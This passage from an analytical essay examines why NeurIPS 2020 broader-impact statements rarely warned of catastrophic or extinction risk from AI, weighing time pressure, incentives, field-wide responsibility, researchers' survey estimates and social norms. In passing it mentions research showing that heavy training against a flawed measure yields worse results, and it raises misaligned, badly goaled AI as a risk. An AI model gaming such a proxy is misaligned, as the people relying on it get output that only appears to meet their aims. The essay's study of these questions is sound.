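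The impact statement for GPT-3 in 2020 was an early step in this direction. Its authors had more resources than most others at NeurIPS, and that gap still explains much of the contrast. A company can ask its model for help with a pathogen and have a biologist grade the answer, while a researcher who proves a theorem about optimisation has nothing to test and could only guess about pathogens.

It therefore makes sense for the maker of a powerful model to assess its misuse, and for the hundreds of papers it builds on not to address the subject. This works less well for models that university groups and small laboratories release themselves, often with no system card. For these models, question 11 is the main prompt that NeurIPS provides, and authors can answer it fully by describing a licence and a filter, without checking whether the model has a dangerous ability.

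## Why so few authors named catastrophic risk

Explicit warnings of human extinction probably appeared in fewer than 1% of the 2020 impact statements, and no later NeurIPS rule has asked for them. At least six reasons could explain why they were so rare, and several could apply to the same author. Each should leave different evidence, either in the statements or in what researchers say outside their papers.

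| Explanation | What to expect if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| The rules allowed silence | Many authors, especially theorists, write nothing |
| Authors had little time or guidance | Short statements about familiar harms, with better ones from teams that had help |
| Self-interest and social pressure | Authors name minor harms, and company authors are the most cautious |
| No single paper causes the harm | Authors leave out any harm that a whole field shares |
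| Authors thought it too unlikely | Researchers put the chance near zero when someone asks them |
| The subject seemed speculative or unprofessional | Researchers who worry about catastrophe say so elsewhere but not in papers |

### Permission to say nothing

Ashurst and colleagues found that only a tenth of the 2020 statements were opt-outs, and that even in Theory 75% of papers included a real attempt at a statement. If the authors who opted out had written a paragraph and mentioned extinction as often as everyone else, they would have added one or two warnings.

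A weaker version of this explanation is that authors were allowed to write very little. Ashurst and colleagues point out that NeurIPS gave authors few reasons to engage deeply and set no standard of quality. Statements in Theory averaged 117 words, compared with 211 in Social Aspects of Machine Learning. This helps explain why many statements were thin, but not why so few named catastrophic risk, since even a two-sentence statement could mention pandemics instead of privacy.

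The explanation is much stronger for the years after 2020. In 2021, a search found a discussion of societal impact in only a third of accepted papers, and theorists can now answer N/A in one sentence.

### Two hours and no outside help

The best evidence on how people wrote the statements comes from an anonymous online survey by Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. They worked at Element AI, a company in Montreal, and circulated the survey through Slack channels, email lists and social media. Fifty people answered, 37 of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year.

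The great majority of those who had submitted papers spent less than two hours on the statement, and about 84% wrote it with only their co-authors. Almost half said it was not challenging. More than 75% believed that the statements did not affect decisions on papers. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate, but 43% were still confident or very confident that theirs was adequate. Most of those who spent under an hour had papers accepted.

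The survey's fifty respondents volunteered, so they are not a representative sample, and Nanayakkara and colleagues describe the survey as small and preliminary. Researchers who resented the rule had a reason to respond, but so did those who supported it. The answers are at least consistent with the impact statements, whose median length was 138 words.

Lack of time and lack of motive are hard to separate here. One respondent called the requirement "one more burden" on overworked researchers, and another admitted, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it." Few people would spend much time on a paragraph they expected nobody to weigh, as Prunkl and colleagues had predicted. Writing the statement also takes time away from the paper just before a deadline, and acceptance depends on the paper.

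More guidance would probably have improved the statements without leading more authors to warn of catastrophe. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% of respondents chose examples of statements, followed by guidelines. But examples also show authors which harms are normal to mention. One respondent expected the statements to become "pro forma" once people could look at earlier papers for "inspiration". Prunkl and colleagues saw a similar trade-off, in which overly prescriptive guidance produces boilerplate and overly loose guidance produces poor statements.

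Owen and Goldberg studied applicants for British funding in nanoscience, a field with no public dispute about machines taking over. The applicants had every reason to take the form seriously, yet they listed mostly minor risks and no future effects on society. Their omissions can be explained by inexperience but not by a taboo on talking about extinction. In 2020, only about 16% of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents sought outside support, while the GPT-3 team had people assigned to the job.

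Time pressure mostly affects authors who have not already thought about catastrophic risk, because in two hours they will write about the harms they know from other papers. Turner and colleagues had been reading about the subject for years, and they warned of policies with "catastrophic impact" in a statement of 90 words, well below the median.

### Careers and employers

Prunkl and colleagues argue that researchers may feel psychological, social or institutional pressure to emphasise the benefits of their work. Authors may therefore concentrate on minor risks, or on risks that do not threaten their own interests or those of their organisation. Prunkl and colleagues expected this to be worst in companies, which may want to play down a risk to protect sales or avoid legal liability. They also mention motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely come to believe what suits them, so an author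 can leave out a danger without being dishonest.

Ashurst and colleagues' figures give this explanation little support. Authors opted out in 11% of papers written entirely by academics, 9% of those with both academic and company authors, and 7% of those written entirely by company authors. The last figure is based on only eight of 122 papers, so the underlying rate could plausibly be from 3% to 12%. The common themes, such as privacy and fairness, were also fairly consistent across affiliation types.

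Opt-outs are a poor measure of self-interest, though, because someone protecting a career or an employer would do better to write about a modest, fixable harm than to opt out. The line between industry and academia is also blurred, since 735 of the papers (39%) had at least one author from a company, and more than 16% had one from Google's parent company, Alphabet. One employer's habits could therefore have affected a large share of the statements without showing up as a difference between the two groups.

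OpenAI and DeepMind researchers wrote two of the three alignment statements, and OpenAI published the year's longest discussion of misuse. If companies had suppressed alarming statements, most of the few about future danger should have come from universities. Both companies employed people to study such dangers. These two alignment papers also presented the danger as something the research would reduce, which is good for a company's reputation.

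Self-interest is a more convincing explanation for why individual authors would avoid admitting that they might be adding to the danger. An author who writes that a method may reinforce bias can propose a test or a better dataset, and may get another paper from it, but one who writes that the method may bring human extinction slightly closer has to explain why they published it. Prunkl and colleagues recommended finding ways to reduce the reputational and legal consequences of naming certain risks, but NeurIPS could do little to make that question less awkward.

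### A danger that belongs to a whole field

Many authors in 2021 argued that their paper added nothing to the harms of a familiar technique. This reasoning is not enough to explain the silence about catastrophe, because authors did not consistently leave out other harms that many papers share. Bias and privacy were among the most common themes of the 2020 statements, and many of the papers that mentioned them had probably made no distinctive contribution to either problem. Ashurst and colleagues found some authors who considered only new impacts, but this was one of several readings of the rule.

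The explanation works better for shared dangers that an author can neither measure nor reduce. It also fits exceptions such as Klicpera and colleagues' warning about biochemical weapons, where few steps separated the method from the weapon.

A small share of a very large harm can still be large. If, for illustration, AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and 100,000 papers contributed equally to that chance, each paper would add a one-in-a-million chance. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths per paper, which is enough to mention in an impact statement.

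That calculation assumes that the risk would shrink in proportion without any one paper. If another group would have published the same idea three months later, the paper adds almost nothing to the risk, and most researchers who write incremental papers could reasonably believe this about their own. Prunkl and colleagues make a different criticism, that the requirement might suggest individual researchers are the right people to judge impact, when reducing harm takes a collective effort. Abuhamad and Rheault likewise wanted conference organisers, institutions and funders to share the responsibility. On this view, researchers were right to leave out the largest dangers, but NeurIPS had not asked anyone else to write about them.

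### What researchers thought the odds were

The main evidence that authors did not think the chance of a catastrophe was practically zero comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. If authors had thought it was, their silence would need no other explanation. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the researchers' 2023 answers with those of 241 language models to the same question.

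AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, including NeurIPS and ICML, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

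O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked a much more open question in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" represented researchers' opinions. They believe theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. Karanam, a member of the team, writes that respondents came from more than 90 countries. According to an earlier report on the same survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the fieldwork took place in summer 2024.

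Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a smaller poll that Cybernews ran in October 2026. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes another by the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 researchers | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
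| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 researchers, over three wordings | The same | 51% gave at least 10%; 26% gave at least 25% |
| UCL, summer 2024 | More than 4,000 researchers | "What worries you most about AI?" | About 3% named existential risk |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | Could a self-improving AI be a major risk to humanity within five years? | 30.4% very plausible, 33.3% somewhat, 7.8% not at all |
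| *Svenska Dagbladet* | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Chance of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some thought too little was known to say |

The AI Impacts figures seem to show that researchers as a group don't consider the danger negligible. The median answer to the general version of the question doubled from 5% to 10% between the last two rounds. But individual researchers disagree enormously. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania's commentary on the December 2024 results, gives 1% as the 25th percentile and 25% as the 75th. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A large minority therefore did think the danger very unlikely, which is enough to explain why they didn't mention it.

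The surveys' obvious weakness is their low response rates, since researchers who find the subject silly may delete the invitation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine learning researcher, declined to take part because of how the survey framed its questions. AI Impacts defends its methods and notes that 15% of the people it invited in 2023 responded, compared with 4% for the UCL survey. Even if everyone who did not respond in December 2024 would have put the risk below 10%, the 759 or so who put it at 10% or more would still be about 4% of everyone invited. That is several times the likely share of statements that explicitly warned of extinction, although the invitations went out four years later.

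NeurIPS authors in 2020 may have left out catastrophic risk more because it seemed distant than because it seemed unlikely. AI Impacts ran no survey between 2016 and 2022, and opinion has moved quickly since. Portfolio reports the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in 2022, but 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. A typical NeurIPS author in 2020 would probably have put such machines about forty years away. That author might have accepted that they could be dangerous and still have seen no reason to mention them in a paragraph about a new way to train image classifiers.

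The UCL result also suggests that many researchers take the danger seriously even if it isn't the first one they think of. As Portfolio points out, a person can think an extreme risk is far from negligible and still worry more about other problems. AI Impacts respondents were also more concerned about other problems. Asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% thought the easier spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, between 69% and 72% for dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

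The virus figure is surprising given how few impact statements named catastrophic risk. Biological weapons are a catastrophic risk that does not depend on future superintelligence, and most of these researchers considered it serious. Even an author who reported only widely held worries would have had good reason to mention engineered pathogens, at least in a paper on biology or chemistry. Researchers' views may have changed since 2020, when no language model could give much useful help in a laboratory.

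### Science fiction

The last explanation is that authors thought the subject did not belong in a serious paper. That attitude certainly existed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 because opinion seemed so divided. Some people feared superintelligent AI would arrive within decades, while in other quarters "these issues are ignored or considered science fiction". In 2020 one of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents made the same comparison: "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels."

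That respondent was complaining about impact statements in general, not about extinction. Others said that their theoretical work was so far from any application that writing a statement was speculative. Some did not feel "qualified" to address broader impact at all. People who felt they were making things up when they described the uses of a theorem were unlikely to discuss catastrophic risk.

Effective altruism is a movement that counts AI among the threats to humanity's existence. According to Scientific American, its critics say this preoccupation with speculative scenarios draws attention away from harms AI already causes in areas such as discrimination, privacy and labour rights. An author who agrees might deliberately leave out extinction to make room for those harms, and would be especially likely to write a good paragraph about bias.

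The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, published the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center explained that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it meant the short statement to overcome this obstacle. The Center was campaigning and had an interest in describing its supporters as reluctant to speak, but its method suggests that the obstacle might be social. Many people signed together, so nobody had to stand out or agree on details. Researchers writing an impact statement did not have that protection.

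There is no sign that NeurIPS banned discussion of catastrophic risk. It accepted Turner and colleagues' paper in 2020, and two years later one of its workshops offered prizes for discussing existential risk. Researchers who raised the subject might have expected disapproval, but the record contains no case of a paper being rejected for it.

Researchers now speak far more openly about catastrophic risk. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano co-wrote the 2020 summarisation paper with Stiennon, and its impact statement went no further than saying that the mistakes of more capable systems would have more severe consequences. Chivers reports Christiano's current view, and AI systems have changed so much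 in six years that he could easily have become more worried, so the difference doesn't show that he held back in 2020.

### The argument from silence

Some people draw a larger conclusion from the missing warnings, that the field treated catastrophic risk as an illegitimate worry. The argument goes as follows:

1. NeurIPS asked authors about the future consequences of their work, including bad ones.
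2. Many authors thought that AI might cause a catastrophe.
3. Very few wrote this down.
4. Therefore a norm among researchers kept the subject out.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* similarly argues that the concern researchers show on social media and in mainstream venues seems "wildly out of step" with surveys in which half of them see at least a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe.

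NeurIPS asked about future consequences, but many scientists believe authors should discuss only harms for which they have evidence. Readers trust a paper because its authors have tested their claims, and they may give the same trust to an untested remark about extinction. Prunkl and colleagues count "overly speculative" statements as a quality problem. They also worry that shallow assessments trivialise ethics, and they compare asking computer scientists to assess social consequences to asking ethicists which methods are computationally feasible. Some of the Nordic researchers in the *Svenska Dagbladet* poll thought the evidence for an AI catastrophe was very weak, and researchers who think so are following ordinary scientific practice when they leave the risk out.

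The main reply is that researchers did not apply this standard to benefits. Influential papers from before the rule rarely justified a connection to any need in society, and in 2020 authors could still make sweeping claims of benefit without evidence. A defender of the standard can answer that authors should have cut unsupported benefits too. That is a fair view of what papers should contain, but it cannot explain what authors left out.

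Evidence for a risk can also be partial. Nobody can measure how often AI causes extinction, but Stiennon and colleagues showed on a small scale that training heavily against a flawed measure produces results people like less. They could extrapolate from that result when they warned about more capable systems, whereas a paper on a faster optimisation method had no comparable result. Under a standard that lets authors extrapolate only from their own results, warnings of future danger would appear in a few alignment papers and almost nowhere else, which is close to what happened.

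The claim that many authors thought a catastrophe possible rests on surveys from later years, which have response problems. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post also questioned whether the probabilities people give in surveys are their considered judgement. Someone may type "10%" because the form requires a number and the future is uncertain, without believing anything that would change how they work or write. This is plausible for many respondents. In the December 2024 survey, though, 72% also wanted more or much more research on AI safety, which suggests that the concern went beyond one question. But people can want more safety research without believing that AI might cause extinction, for example because chatbots make mistakes.

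That few authors wrote about catastrophe is itself an inference, though a fairly safe one for explicit warnings of extinction.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without some idea of how often authors write down worries that are acceptable to raise. Misinformation provides a rough comparison. Hardly anyone considers it an improper subject for a machine learning paper, and 83% of the researchers surveyed in December 2024 were seriously concerned about it. But only 6% of the 2020 statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues sampled touched on media and misinformation, about a fourteenth of the share who worried. The share concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals was 46%, so at the same ratio about 3% of statements would have mentioned it.

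The comparison is crude because the two figures are four years apart, and deepfakes became a much more familiar problem in between. Many papers also have no connection with the media, whereas all of them are involved in the progress of AI. Still, 3% is close to the few per cent that seems a reasonable upper limit for remarks about long-term risk of any kind. The gap between surveys and statements is nearly as wide for a subject with no stigma as it is for extinction. Most of the gap is probably the ordinary difference between what people worry about and what they put in a short paragraph about their own work.

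Co-authorship widens that gap further. Most respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey wrote the statement within the group of co-authors, and a cautious group is likely to print only what all its members accept. Suppose a paper has four authors who form their opinions independently, and each has a 51% chance of putting the risk at 10% or more. The chance that all four do is 0.51⁴, or about 7%. Real co-authors influence one another and often think alike, so the true figure would be higher. But a single sceptic, particularly a senior one, could have a sentence about catastrophic risk removed even if the wider field had no norm against it.

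Researchers may share a norm about form, that a paper should stick to modest claims close to its results, or a norm about subject, that serious people don't talk about machines ending the world. A norm about form would also have discouraged grand claims of benefit, but some papers made them anyway. A norm about subject should have led reviewers to object when someone broke it, or authors to report cutting a sentence because of how it would look. Neither has turned up in the published reviews and surveys, though most of the 2020 reviews were never public and Abuhamad and Rheault did not ask about cuts. The best testimony for a norm about subject remains the Center for AI Safety's remark that such concerns are hard to voice and Müller and Bostrom's that some people considered them science fiction, but neither remark was about impact statements.
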